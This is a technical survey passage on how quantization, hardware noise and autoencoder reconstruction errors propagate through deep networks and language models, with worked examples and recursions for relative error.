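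| Gain per block | Final noise-to-signal ratio | Final relative error | Share from the first 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1.05 | 0.434 | 0.66 | 83% |

At a gain of 1.05, most of the final error comes from the early blocks, so storing those blocks more precisely would reduce it most. An extra bit per weight roughly halves the rounding step and cuts every source ratio to a quarter. This lowers the relative error from 0.66 to 0.33, which is still higher than in a network with a gain of 1 and no extra bit.

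Zhou and colleagues measured gains and source ratios in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, whose weights they had quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ. This common method adjusts the remaining weights after each rounding step to compensate for the error. Inherited error was the largest part of the total in the early, middle and late thirds of the models. One would expect this of almost any deep residual network. For example, if the gain is 1 and the source errors are equal, 95% of the error energy after block 20 is inherited.

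The two smallest models amplified errors steadily in their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed them on unchanged or shrank them slightly, except in a few blocks with high gains. Larger models also had smaller source errors in most layers. With the measured values filled in, the shortened recursion accounted for 98% of the variation in observed error, on a logarithmic scale, on HellaSwag, a set of commonsense questions, and 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The term dropped from the recursion still mattered at some layers, particularly in the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

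The evidence that larger models amplify errors less has two weaknesses. The gains are computed from energy summed over all channels, so a few very large channels can dominate them. The gains may also depend on the size of the error. At 3 bits, the smallest model kept only 30.6% of its above-chance benchmark performance and the largest kept 87.9%, so the small model's gains were measured in a much more heavily disturbed network. Measuring the gains again at 8 bits, where the errors are smaller, would show whether the amplification comes from the model itself or from the size of the errors.

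### Ranking models by signal-to-noise ratio

Zhou and colleagues also ran their pairwise test of the signal-to-noise ratio on copies of the same model, leaving out pairs whose retained performance differed by no more than one percentage point. When the copies differed only in number of bits, the one with the higher ratio kept more performance in 98.3% of 177 pairs. This is an easy test, since fewer bits are nearly always worse. When the copies differed only in quantization method, the one with the higher ratio kept more performance in 87% to 89% of 189 pairs.

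The method of averaging the ratio hardly affected these comparisons between copies of the same model. It mattered more for models of different sizes, where pooling all the energy cut the agreement to 47.7% and using the 99th percentile of channels gave only 67.7%. A likely reason is that copies of the same model share the same oversized channels, which distort both sides of the comparison similarly, while the oversized channels differ between models of different sizes.

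Even the good summaries only rank models, so an engineer cannot use them to predict how many points of accuracy a model will lose at a given ratio.

### What determines a source error

The source error is the part one can calculate without running the disturbed network. Take one output of a layer, with weights $w$ and rounding error $\delta w$, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of average products of the layer's exact inputs, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. The energy of the correct output is proportional to $w^{\top}\Sigma w$ and that of the error to $\delta w^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta w$. Zhou and colleagues split their ratio, in decibels, into $M + S - N$, where

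$$M = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta w\rVert^2},\quad S = 10\log_{10}\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma w}{\lVert w\rVert^2},\quad N = 10\log_{10}\frac{\delta w^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta w}{\lVert\delta w\rVert^2}.$$

$M$ compares the sizes of the weights and their errors. $S$ measures how much input energy lies along the weights, and $N$ measures how much lies along the rounding error. The split is exact for any error distribution.

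For example, a relative weight error of 9.5%, typical of 4-bit rounding, gives $M = 20.4$ decibels. If the inputs have equal energy in all directions, $S$ and $N$ cancel and the relative output error is also 9.5%. If the same rounded weights receive inputs with ten times as much energy along the rounding error as along the weights, the ratio drops to 10.4 decibels and the relative output error rises to 30%.

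Reducing the number of bits mainly lowered $M$. Changing the task can't affect $M$, because the weights stay the same, but it changed the other two terms. GSM8K had the lowest source ratio of the three tasks, mostly because its inputs had more energy along the rounding errors. At 3 bits, plain rounding to the nearest value had poor values of both $M$ and $N$. GPTQ was limited mainly by a low $M$, which is consistent with how it moves weights further from their original values to repair the output. Model size changed all three terms, so no single cause explains why larger models have smaller source errors.

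### The same weight error in trained and random networks

A common explanation for why 4-bit models work well is that their weights stay close to the originals. Chen and colleagues tested this by applying the same rounding to trained and randomly initialized networks. They used NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each group of 16 weights shares a scale and each weight is stored as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. They rounded to the nearest value and left the token vectors, normalization layers and output matrix in their original precision.

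The relative weight error in Qwen3-32B was 9.48% with trained weights and 9.51% with random ones. But on C4, a collection of web text, the error in the final hidden state was 5.5 times as long in the random network, and the relative error was 6.7 times as large. In OLMo3-7B, the random network's final error was 20.2 times as long and its relative error 3.7 times as large. Most of the 20-fold gap comes from the length of the hidden states, so the relative error is the fairer comparison. In three other models, from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, random weights raised the final relative error by a factor of 4.0 to 7.9. The small weight error therefore can't fully explain why the final error is small in trained networks.

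The random networks behaved almost exactly as random-network theory predicts. In Qwen3-32B, the cross term between inherited and update errors was at most 0.16% of the update error's energy, so the energies added up. The absolute error grew roughly as depth^0.80 and the relative error as depth^0.30. If the update errors had been equal in every block, the absolute error would have grown as the square root of depth. It grew faster because the update errors increased before levelling off.

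### The recurrence for the relative error

In the trained network, the energies no longer simply add up. To find out where the difference arises, Chen and colleagues divide the squared-error recurrence for residual networks by the squared length of the new hidden state. The result is an exact formula for the change in squared relative error:

$$r_\ell^2 - r_{\ell-1}^2 = \frac{\lVert u_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}\left[\frac{\lVert\Delta u_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert u_\ell\rVert^2} - r_{\ell-1}^2\right] + \frac{2\langle\Delta h_{\ell-1},\Delta u_\ell\rangle}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2} - \frac{2\langle h_{\ell-1},u_\ell\rangle}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}\,r_{\ell-1}^2.$$

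The first term is the added error. It is positive if the update has a larger relative error than the hidden state it is added to, and it grows with the ratio of the update's size to the hidden state's. The second term is negative when the update's error opposes the inherited error, an effect called counteraction. The third term is dilution, which lowers the relative error when the update lengthens the correct hidden state.

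Suppose a block inherits a relative error of 0.15, and its update has a relative error of 0.3 and is a fifth as long as the new hidden state. The added-error term is then $0.04\times(0.09-0.0225) = 0.0027$. This is 12% of the inherited squared error of 0.0225, a large increase for one of 64 blocks.

Over all 64 blocks of the trained Qwen3-32B on C4, counteraction cancelled 63.4% of the summed added-error term, and dilution cancelled another 18.4%, mostly in the later blocks. In the random network, the two together cancelled 0.09%. Across five models and three datasets, counteraction cancelled an average of 50.4%, excluding the rare positions where the lengths of the two hidden states differ by more than half. Including those positions lowers the average to 30.4%, although the mean final error hardly changes. Counteraction therefore seems to work less well where an error has become extreme.

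The formula also helps explain why the same model has larger errors on some texts than on others. In the later blocks of Qwen3-32B, the relative error grew faster on GSM8K than on web text. The updates were about equally long on both, but the hidden states were shorter on GSM8K, so the same update error produced a larger relative error. Chen and colleagues rescaled the updates from block 36 onward so that their lengths relative to the hidden states matched those on web text. This reduced the final squared relative error on GSM8K from 0.121 to 0.062.

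### Removing the counteraction

Chen and colleagues tested whether the network depends on update errors counteracting the inherited error, since a negative term in the sum does not prove that it does. They changed the directions, but not the lengths, of the update errors in blocks 17 to 48, where the counteraction is strongest. Making each update error orthogonal to the inherited error made the final relative error 2.94 times as large. Reversing every update error that opposed the inherited error made it 8.41 times as large. The KL divergence of the output rose sharply in both tests.

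If the counteraction term is deleted from the sum over all blocks and the other terms are unchanged, the final relative error should grow about 2.1-fold. Removing counteraction in only half of the blocks had a larger effect because later blocks then received a larger error and added larger errors of their own, and the summed added-error term rose 4.3-fold. Treating the three terms as independent therefore underestimates the effect of counteraction.

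### How blocks produce the counteraction

Chen and colleagues also separated each update error into the block's own rounding error (the source error) and the quantized block's response to its disturbed input. The two parts were similar in size, but the response to the disturbed input produced 99.9% of the counteraction.

This fits the earlier finding that layers of trained models correct each other, but it is more specific. In Qwen3-32B, the update error opposed the inherited error in 82.5% of blocks. In 65.6% of blocks, the update itself pointed on average along the hidden state rather than against it. A general tendency for updates to oppose the hidden state would not produce this pattern.

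Counteraction develops during pretraining. At the start of training, the cosine between inherited and update errors was close to zero in OLMo3-7B and in two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. It became more negative at later checkpoints, and by the end it was negative across most of the network. None of these models was trained with quantization noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the randomness of gradient descent might favour networks that correct small errors, but they leave the question open.

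### Two meanings of interaction

The gain that Zhou and colleagues measure falls when a block's response opposes the inherited error, so it already includes nearly all of the counteraction that Chen and colleagues found. The term that Zhou and colleagues drop is mainly the overlap between the processed inherited error and the block's new source error.

A block's own rounding error contributes less than 0.1% of the counteraction, which means that source errors are on balance nearly orthogonal to inherited ones. This supports dropping that term, but only partly, because the term also includes the overlap between the source error and the block's response, which the September study did not isolate. Computing both decompositions on one quantized model would settle the remaining doubt.

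A gain near 1 can thus result from substantial cancellation. If the inherited error has length 1, the response has length 0.5, and the cosine between them is −0.3, the error energy after the block is 0.95, compared with 1.25 for an orthogonal response. Over ten such blocks, the energy would fall to 0.6 in the first case and rise to 9.3 in the second. The simpler recursion doesn't make the problem easier, because calculating a gain in advance still requires the angle between the inherited error and the response.

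One experiment used 3-bit GPTQ on models of up to 14 billion parameters and pooled the energy of all tokens, while the other used 4-bit rounding, mainly on a 32-billion-parameter model, and averaged over positions. The quantization method is unlikely to matter much, because Chen and colleagues found almost the same cosines in Qwen3-4B with plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ, which protects the weights of strongly active channels. Rounding the activations as well made little difference in Qwen3-32B. The number of bits may matter more, because counteraction was weaker at positions with extreme errors, which should be more common at 3 bits. This could partly explain the high gains in the smallest models.

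### Why the output changes less than the hidden state

Counteraction slows the growth of the error, but the final error is still substantial. Averaged over three datasets, the final relative error in Qwen3-32B was about 0.245, and the hidden state after the last normalization had turned by 12.5 degrees. Yet the cross-entropy loss, which measures how well the model predicts the actual next token, rose by only 0.019 to 0.040.

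The output matrix has one weight vector per token, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. In 5,120 dimensions, turning the hidden state in a random direction hardly changes its angle to any one fixed vector. Chen and colleagues calculate that this angle should change, on average, by the size of the turn divided by 89.7. They measured a divisor of 78.6, so the angles to the token vectors changed by 0.16 degrees. The direction of the turn is not exactly random, but assuming that it is works quite well here.

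Let $\alpha$ be the turn and $\theta_k$ the angle between the hidden state and the vector of token $k$. If the length stays the same, the relative change in the score is

$$\frac{\Delta z_k}{z_k} = (\cos\alpha - 1) + \tan\theta_k\,\sin\alpha\;q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is a random number with mean zero and an average size of 1/89.7. For a turn of 12.5 degrees, the first part shrinks every score by 2.4%, which leaves their order unchanged. The typical size of the second part is 1.4% for a token at 80 degrees and 14% for one at 89 degrees. Tokens with high scores tend to have smaller angles, so their scores change less in relative terms.

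This is only part of the explanation, because softmax depends on absolute differences between scores. The random part of the absolute change is proportional to $\sin\theta_k$, which is 0.98 at 80 degrees and 1.00 at 89, so it is nearly the same for both tokens if their vectors are equally long. A leading token's probability is stable largely because softmax divides by the total. Lowering a token's score by 0.1 relative to all the others reduces a probability of 0.95 only to about 0.945, but cuts a probability of 0.001 by almost 10%. Errors in the output layer's scores therefore affect confident predictions much less than close decisions.

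### Fitting each layer to the errors it inherits

GPTQ and similar methods choose rounded weights $\hat W$ that give nearly the same outputs as the original weights $W$ on the same inputs. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* writes this objective as the squared length of $XW^{\top} - X\hat W^{\top}$, where each row of $X$ is the input for one token of a calibration text. In use, however, the layer receives inputs $\hat X$ that already contain errors. One can include them by minimizing

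$$\lVert XW^{\top} - \hat X\hat W^{\top}\rVert^2$$

instead. Arai and Ichikawa's *Quantization Error Propagation* (2025) belongs to this family. According to Chen and colleagues, it carries the errors of earlier layers into the calibration of each new layer and adjusts the layer's target to compensate for them. GPTAQ (2025) likewise calibrates against the outputs of the exact model, and Qronos (2026) alternates between correcting errors and rounding.

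If we ignore the rounding of the new layer for a moment, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. With $E = \hat X - X$ for the inherited error, the solution is

$$\hat W^{\top} = W^{\top} - (\hat X^{\top}\hat X)^{-1}\hat X^{\top}E\,W^{\top}.$$

A quantizer can then round these adjusted weights instead of the original ones. The correction depends on $\hat X^{\top}E$, which measures how well the disturbed inputs predict their own error.

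The possible gain from adjusting the weights therefore varies widely, and is largest when errors are systematic or inputs are redundant. Suppose a layer has a single input of variance 1 with independent noise of variance 0.04. The best weight is 4% smaller than the original, and it reduces the error energy only from 0.04 to 0.038. If the error instead shrinks the input by 20% every time, a weight 1.25 times as large removes it completely. If two inputs carry the same signal with independent noise, splitting the weight between them halves the error energy. A correction fitted to one kind of text may fail on another.

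In a residual network, the choice of calibration target determines which errors are removed. A block that reproduces its exact update despite a wrong input adds no new error, but the error it inherited remains in the residual stream. To remove that too, the block's update would also have to include the negative of that error. Trained blocks already cancel some inherited error without calibration, so a method that suppresses their response to it also suppresses this cancellation.

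Smaller hidden errors do not guarantee better predictions. Chen and colleagues cite work on the final block in which a lower mean squared error accompanied worse token predictions. Some methods therefore account for how errors affect the model's output. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* weights each calibration token by how strongly its loss responds to changes in the layer's output. In simulations at 3 and 4 bits, the loss added by quantization was about a third of that with GPTQ, but no full language model was tested.

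### Transformers that reuse their layers

A looped transformer applies the same stack of blocks several times, so it has the depth of a large model with the memory needs of a small one. Quantization gives it the same weight errors in every loop. If the hidden state changes little between loops, the errors these introduce in each loop will also point in similar directions. If each of four loops adds an error of length 1, the total error has length 4 when the errors are aligned and 2 when they are orthogonal.

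*LoopQuant* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the error that quantization adds in loop $t$ into two parts. The local error is the error the quantized loop would make on the exact hidden state. The trajectory error is the additional mismatch caused by the loop receiving a hidden state that has already drifted. Algebraically, it is the same difference of four terms that Zhou and colleagues call the interaction error.

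The trajectory error was comparatively small in ordinary transformers with rounded weights, where it is roughly the weight error multiplied by the input error. Zhao and colleagues also round the activations. Once an activation drifts by more than a rounding step, its rounding error is almost unrelated to the one it would have had in the exact run. The trajectory error can then be as large as the local error, even if the drift is small compared with the signal.

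To estimate the harm, Zhao and colleagues expand the change in the loss to second order in the errors $v_t$ that the loops add:

$$\Delta\mathcal L \approx \sum_t g_t^{\top}v_t + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} v_i^{\top}C_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The vector $g_t$ measures how sensitive the loss is to an error in loop $t$, and $C_{ij}$ shows whether errors in loops $i$ and $j$ make each other worse. *LoopQuant* runs the model with some loops at 4-bit activations and others at 8-bit, measures the loss, and assigns the available bits to the loops where they help most, rather than calculating these terms from the weights. With four loops there are only 16 combinations to try. *LoopQuant* also uses the same transformation of the activations for all loops and fits a few scaling and clipping values for each loop on the hidden states that the quantized model produces.

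On Ouro-2.6B, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, the method with 4-bit weights and activations outperformed every compared method with 8-bit activations. It reduced memory by 65.3% and generated text 1.7 times as fast as the 16-bit model. This result reflects all the method's steps together, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from fitting to the disturbed hidden states.

If a network rounds its whole hidden state after every step, adding steps beyond a certain depth can make the result worse. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves an error bound for networks that replace one precise computation with $D$ small low-precision steps. The error from using a limited number of steps falls like $1/D$, but rounding the whole state after every step adds a penalty proportional to $D$ to the bound. For example, if 1,000 steps each add 0.001 to a number that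 starts at 0 and is stored in multiples of 0.01, the number is rounded back to 0 after every step.

The remedy is to store the part lost in rounding and add it to the next step. The remainders then cancel from one step to the next, and the final total in the example is within half a rounding step of the correct value, 1. In Soltanalian's bound for networks, this replaces the penalty proportional to depth with one that does not grow with the number of steps. The method needs extra precision only to store a single remainder, which each step overwrites.

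## Dense and correlated representations

Adding up the variances of errors is correct only if the errors are uncorrelated. For example, a neuron might sum 400 inputs, each with a weight of 1/20 and an error of typical size 0.01. If the errors are independent, the error of the sum is also 0.01. If they are identical, it is 0.2. If every pair of errors has a correlation of only 0.01, the error of the sum is about 0.022, more than twice the prediction for independent errors. Telling such a weak correlation from zero would take around 40,000 samples.

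For errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the variance of the sum is

$$\sigma^2\Big[(1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2 + \rho\,\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

In the example, the sum of the squared weights is 1 and the square of the summed weights is 400. The second number grows with the number of inputs, so correlation increases the variance more in wide layers. With 4,096 inputs and weights of 1/64, a correlation of 0.00024 doubles the variance.

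Weights of mixed sign weaken the effect. If half of the 400 weights are 1/20 and the other half −1/20, they sum to zero, and an error shared by all inputs cancels. With random signs, the weights typically sum to about 1 or −1 instead of 20, so a shared error of 0.01 produces an output error of about 0.01, as if the errors were independent. This is why random-network theory can add variances even though every neuron in a layer receives the same inherited errors.

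Trained weights do not have random signs, however. If each error has the same sign as the weight that multiplies it, all the products are positive, and the error of the sum is again 0.2. The effect of correlations between errors therefore depends on the weights.

### Shared and independent noise in analog hardware

Engineers who build analog neural networks met this problem early, because these networks represent numbers by physical quantities like light intensity or voltage, and every component adds noise. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (Semenova, Porte and colleagues, 2019) takes its noise levels from an optical network. In that network, the camera mainly added separate noise to each neuron, while the laser and the light modulator disturbed many neurons at once.

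In modelled networks of linear neurons with positive weights, each neuron averaged the outputs of the 200 neurons in the previous layer. Averaging reduces the variance of independent noise to 1/200 but leaves shared noise unchanged. A single input neuron is especially harmful because its noise reaches every later neuron and becomes shared. Feeding the input to about ten copies of that neuron raised the signal-to-noise ratio at the output by about 30%.

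The theory did not cover nonlinear or trained networks until Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, extended it. Suppose the neurons in a layer have shared noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma_U^2$. A neuron in the next layer with weights $w_j$ then receives new noise of variance

$$\sigma_C^2\Big(\sum_j w_j\Big)^2 + \sigma_U^2\sum_j w_j^2.$$

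The theory avoids calculating these sums for each neuron by estimating them from the mean and the mean square of all weights in the matrix. This can badly underestimate shared noise. In an $n$ by $n$ matrix of random weights with variance $1/n$, the squared sum of one neuron's weights is 1 on average, but the estimate from the matrix mean is only about $1/n$ because positive and negative sums from different neurons cancel in the mean.

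Noise from earlier layers also passes through the activation function, which multiplies the noise variance by the square of the function's slope. In simulated networks of 12 layers with uniform weights, the noise stayed about constant when the steepest slope was 1. When it was 1.5, the noise grew at first and then levelled off, and the first-order formula became less accurate with depth. The levelling off was observed in simulation but not proved.

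This limit on noise does not ensure that a network preserves the differences between inputs. Semenova and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the average output for one input divided by its standard deviation over repeated runs. A network that outputs 0.5 for every input, with noise of 0.001, would have a high ratio of 500, but its output would carry no information about the input. Small slopes shrink the differences between inputs as well as the noise, as in the ordered phase of a random network.

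The tests on trained networks covered handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and a chaotic time series. Each network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the predicted ratios agreed well with simulations. Nobody compared the predictions with the output of a physical device.

Semenova and Brunner (2022), in *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks*, use the distinction between the two types of noise by adding a "ghost neuron" to a layer. This neuron receives no input, so its output is only noise, and subtracting its output from that of every other neuron removes the shared additive noise. But the subtraction also adds the ghost neuron's independent noise, which doubles the independent variance at each neuron.

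After averaging, the ghost neuron more than doubles the variance from independent noise, because it adds the same noise to every neuron and averaging can't remove it. Averaging 100 neurons would reduce an independent variance of 1 to 0.01 without the ghost neuron, but only to 1.01 with it. If the original shared noise had a variance of 10, the ghost neuron still lowers the total from 10.01 to 1.01. Semenova and Brunner reduce the remaining noise by replacing each neuron with a small group of copies and averaging their outputs. On a trained digit classifier, the two methods together raised the signal-to-noise ratio fourfold and restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

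### Random faults in different layers

The errors of different layers can be independent even if errors within a layer are not. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, studied soft errors, which are random bit flips in a chip. They first let faults occur in only one layer $\ell$ and measure the resulting relative error $r_\ell$ at the output. For faults in all layers at once, they predict

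$$r = \sqrt{\sum_\ell r_\ell^2}.$$

If three layers cause errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on their own, the predicted error for all three together is 0.245. Huang and colleagues compared this rule with fault simulations on the image classifiers VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18, using 32 random combinations of fault rates across layers. The predictions fitted the simulations well, and with this and other shortcuts they could speed up fault simulation almost a hundredfold.

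This success is consistent with the counteraction that Chen and colleagues later measured in quantized language models, in 2026. The $r_\ell$ are measured at the output, so they include the effect of later layers on each error. If the network responds linearly and the faults are independent, the energies of the resulting errors add even when later layers cancel most of each error. Because of the counteraction, though, one can't calculate the $r_\ell$ by assuming that a block's response is unrelated to the error it inherits.

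Huang and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they predict how an error propagates, treating weights and errors as independent. Under this assumption, each layer multiplies the variances of signal and error by the same factor, so the relative error stays constant. In their two classifiers, the relative error varied only a little from layer to layer. But bit flips occur at random, while the rounding error of a stored weight is the same on every input and can interact with regularities in the inputs.

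### Huge values and unrepresentative averages

Massive activations are very large channel values in language models. According to earlier work summarized by Delisle and Tan (2026) in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, early feed-forward layers write these values into the residual stream, where they cause later tokens to attend heavily to the tokens that carry them. The values can be nearly the same regardless of the text's topic.

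Dense and correlated representations violate the assumption of Gaussian inputs, so predictions based on it underestimate rounding error. Suppose an engineer rounds a hidden state to 255 evenly spaced values, centered on zero, that must cover its largest entry. If the entries are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the largest is around 4 and the values are about 0.03 apart. If one channel is at 400, the values are about 3.1 apart, a hundred times the Gaussian prediction, and most of the other entries round to zero.

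Massive activations also make averages unrepresentative. Delisle and Tan examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. Let $w_1$ be the share of that direction. If an error lies almost entirely outside it, then

$$\frac{\text{relative error energy outside the direction}}{\text{relative error energy overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

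When the dominant component holds 99% of the signal energy, the usual noise-to-signal ratio understates the relative error in everything else by a factor of 100. This is probably also why the total-energy summary fails to rank quantized models of different sizes.

A dominant direction can also make errors appear to grow with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, this direction holds 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% after the final block. If the error were 20% of the remaining variance at every depth, the overall noise-to-signal ratio would be about 0.013 in the middle of the network and 0.18 at the end. A researcher could easily report this as a more than tenfold amplification when only the dominant direction's share of the variance had changed.

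Leaving out the first token sometimes solves the problem. It reduced the share of the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Density and correlation through depth

The constructions that compute in superposition require that only a few features be active at once. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) seem to find the opposite in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the last token's hidden state for 1,000 text samples and report that activations become denser with depth. Most channels had small values in the first layers, and the majority grew steadily from there.

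A representation with more large channels does not necessarily have more active features. A single feature whose direction has equal entries in all channels makes every channel nonzero, and a suitable rotation would put the same feature into one channel. If more features were active, predictions that assume sparse features would underestimate the interference.

Part of the increase also comes from the growth of the residual stream, which normalization removes before the next computation. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each channel's average value over the samples, so some of the growth could come from an offset that all inputs share. Their result shows that channels are not sparse in late layers, but not how many features are active.

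They also found strong correlations between successive layers. Across the samples, the correlation between each channel's values before and after each part of a block was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and increased with depth. The residual connection makes this almost unavoidable, since an update uncorrelated with the hidden state and with a tenth of its variance leaves a correlation of 0.95.

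Correlated hidden states undermine the assumption that interference is independent from layer to layer. If the same features stay active and keep similar directions, they may interfere in the same way at each layer, and a prediction of the total error that assumes independence would be too low. If later updates oppose the earlier error, the prediction would be too high. Which case applies depends on how the errors are correlated, and this can't be inferred from the correlation of the hidden states alone. For instance, unrelated rounding errors in two weight matrices turn the same hidden state into two unrelated errors.

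### Sparse autoencoders as a test

Sparse autoencoders look for sparse features more directly by approximating each hidden state as a sparse sum of feature directions from a learned dictionary. They often use around 60 directions per hidden state. Researchers can insert the reconstruction in place of the original state to see how its error affects the network.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, recount that Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstruction errors raised the model's loss more than random disturbances of equal length, and called these errors pathological. This suggests that the autoencoder missed more than patternless noise, which should do no more harm than the random disturbances.

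Two follow-up studies on GPT-2 in the same year compared the reconstruction errors with a disturbance along the difference between two real hidden states, instead of with random noise. The reconstruction errors were no worse than this new control. The original result was apparently due less to the autoencoders than to random noise being an unusually harmless disturbance.

Correlations are a likely explanation. Suppose real hidden states have 4,096 dimensions but vary mostly along 100 directions, and later layers respond only to those. Random noise would have 2.4% of its energy in those directions. An error of the same length that lies entirely within them would have 41 times as much energy there. A prediction that assumes the error is spread evenly over all directions would therefore greatly underestimate its effect on later layers, even if it had the size of the error right.

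Engels and colleagues then measured how well linear functions of the hidden state predict the errors. They used published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the predictions on 150,000 tokens and testing them on another 97,000. The predictions explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error, and between 15% and 72% of the error vector itself, depending on the autoencoder.

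An independent noise term would have made both numbers zero. The autoencoders' reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original hidden states, but shortening alone does not explain the predicted errors. It would produce errors that point along the hidden state, with a cosine of 1, and the predicted errors had a cosine of only about 0.5 with it.

Large and small autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens, so the difficulty comes partly from the hidden states. But later layers couldn't use these linear predictions to repair the error, because the predictions start from the exact hidden state and later layers in the disturbed network receive only the reconstruction.

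Reconstruction errors may also contain information that the model needs. Experiments from 2025 tested this in Gemma 2 2B with phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which must be followed by a plural verb. Replacing the errors at the last word with their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced performance to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is normal. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their usual values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

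Much of the damage therefore passed through features that the dictionaries contained at those later layers. The earlier errors may have included intermediate steps in computing these features. Alternatively, the averaged errors may have produced hidden states unlike any that normally occur in the model, causing its later computations to fail.

### A dominant direction in the dictionary

Delisle and Tan show that massive activations can make an autoencoder look much better than it is. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the hidden states, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The usual score therefore understated this error about 890-fold.

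The dominant direction also disturbs the dictionary. An autoencoder could represent it with one feature, but it can do equally well with several features that point partly along it and whose sideways parts cancel. For example, two features of strength 100, at 60 degrees on either side of the dominant direction, add up to 100 along it, and their sideways parts of 87 cancel. Deleting one of them leaves a sideways error of 87.

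Researchers often measure a feature's importance by deleting it and recording how much the loss increases. In the example, either feature would seem very important, although another training run could have produced a different pair. This happened in the five most affected models, where on average between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. Among 50 random features, only 19 to 27 had no match.

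Delisle and Tan checked the explanation by removing only the sideways part of each top-ranked feature's contribution. In the four models they tested, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature. The size of such a source error comes from a cancellation inside the dictionary, so adding up the variances of the features' contributions would give the wrong size.

### A failed tool or a dense representation

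A large reconstruction error could mean that too many features are active for any sparse description, or that the autoencoder is bad at finding the features. One way to tell the difference is to change the autoencoder while keeping the language model fixed.

The unstable rankings are not evidence of density by this test. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on the strength of active features raised the share of top-ranked features that recurred in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing the number of active features and the reconstruction error by less than 1%. Without the penalty, the training objective did not determine which features were chosen, so the instability is weak evidence about the model.

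Massive activations are not the main reason for the remaining error that Engels and colleagues analysed. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text. They also used the published Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders, for which Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2% to 5% larger than one would calculate from the overall score.

Engels and colleagues separate the linearly predictable part of the error from the rest. In the middle layers they studied, the predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, as expected if it consisted of features not yet learned. The unpredictable part stayed about the same over a wide range of dictionary sizes. A second autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to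 their size.

This is the best evidence here that part of the hidden state is hard to describe sparsely, but it isn't conclusive. The comparison kept the number of active features at about 60. If a typical hidden state has 500 active features, even a perfect dictionary limited to 60 would leave an error. In some other layers, the unpredictable part of the error did shrink with larger dictionaries.

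Representations that aren't dense can also be hard for these dictionaries to capture. Engels and colleagues describe features in Mistral and Llama models that lie on a circle, which no single direction can represent. Even if only one such feature were active at a time, an autoencoder would still need several directions for it. It would help to run the same tests on artificial hidden states with a known number of active features and see which error patterns appear.

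### Using the measured covariance

If correlations are the problem, the most obvious repair is to measure them. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the errors entering a neuron with weights $w$. The variance of the error in its weighted sum is then exactly

$$w^{\top}C\,w,$$

whatever the correlations are. In the example with 400 inputs, this gives 0.022 without any assumption of independence.

For rounded weights, the covariance $Q$ of a layer's source errors follows from the weight errors and the exact inputs, without a run of the quantized model. To carry inherited errors through the layer, one can multiply by its Jacobian $J$ and add $Q$:

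$$C_\ell = J_\ell\,C_{\ell-1}\,J_\ell^{\top} + Q_\ell.$$

The recursion accounts for counteraction, because $J_\ell$ includes the block's response to the inherited error. It leaves out the correlation between inherited and source errors, which seems to be small in quantized models. It also uses one Jacobian for all inputs, although the real Jacobian varies by token, and it fails when errors are too large for a linear approximation.

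The covariance matrix is also hard to measure. In 4,096 dimensions, it has 8.4 million distinct entries. If the calibration text has fewer tokens than dimensions, the measured activations do not vary at all in some directions, and an error in one of those directions would look harmless. A matrix measured on web text may not suit mathematics problems. Rare extreme tokens can dominate the matrix or be missing from it, and either way it describes ordinary tokens poorly.

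An alternative to keeping the covariance in the calculation is whitening, which rescales the hidden states so that all directions have about the same variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening the autoencoder's inputs reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4%. But the total error rose to 2.4 times its original value, because whitening gives the dominant direction no more weight than any other. Whether that is a good trade depends on how strongly later layers respond to each direction, which can't be determined from the covariance of the hidden states.

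### Separating or spreading the outliers

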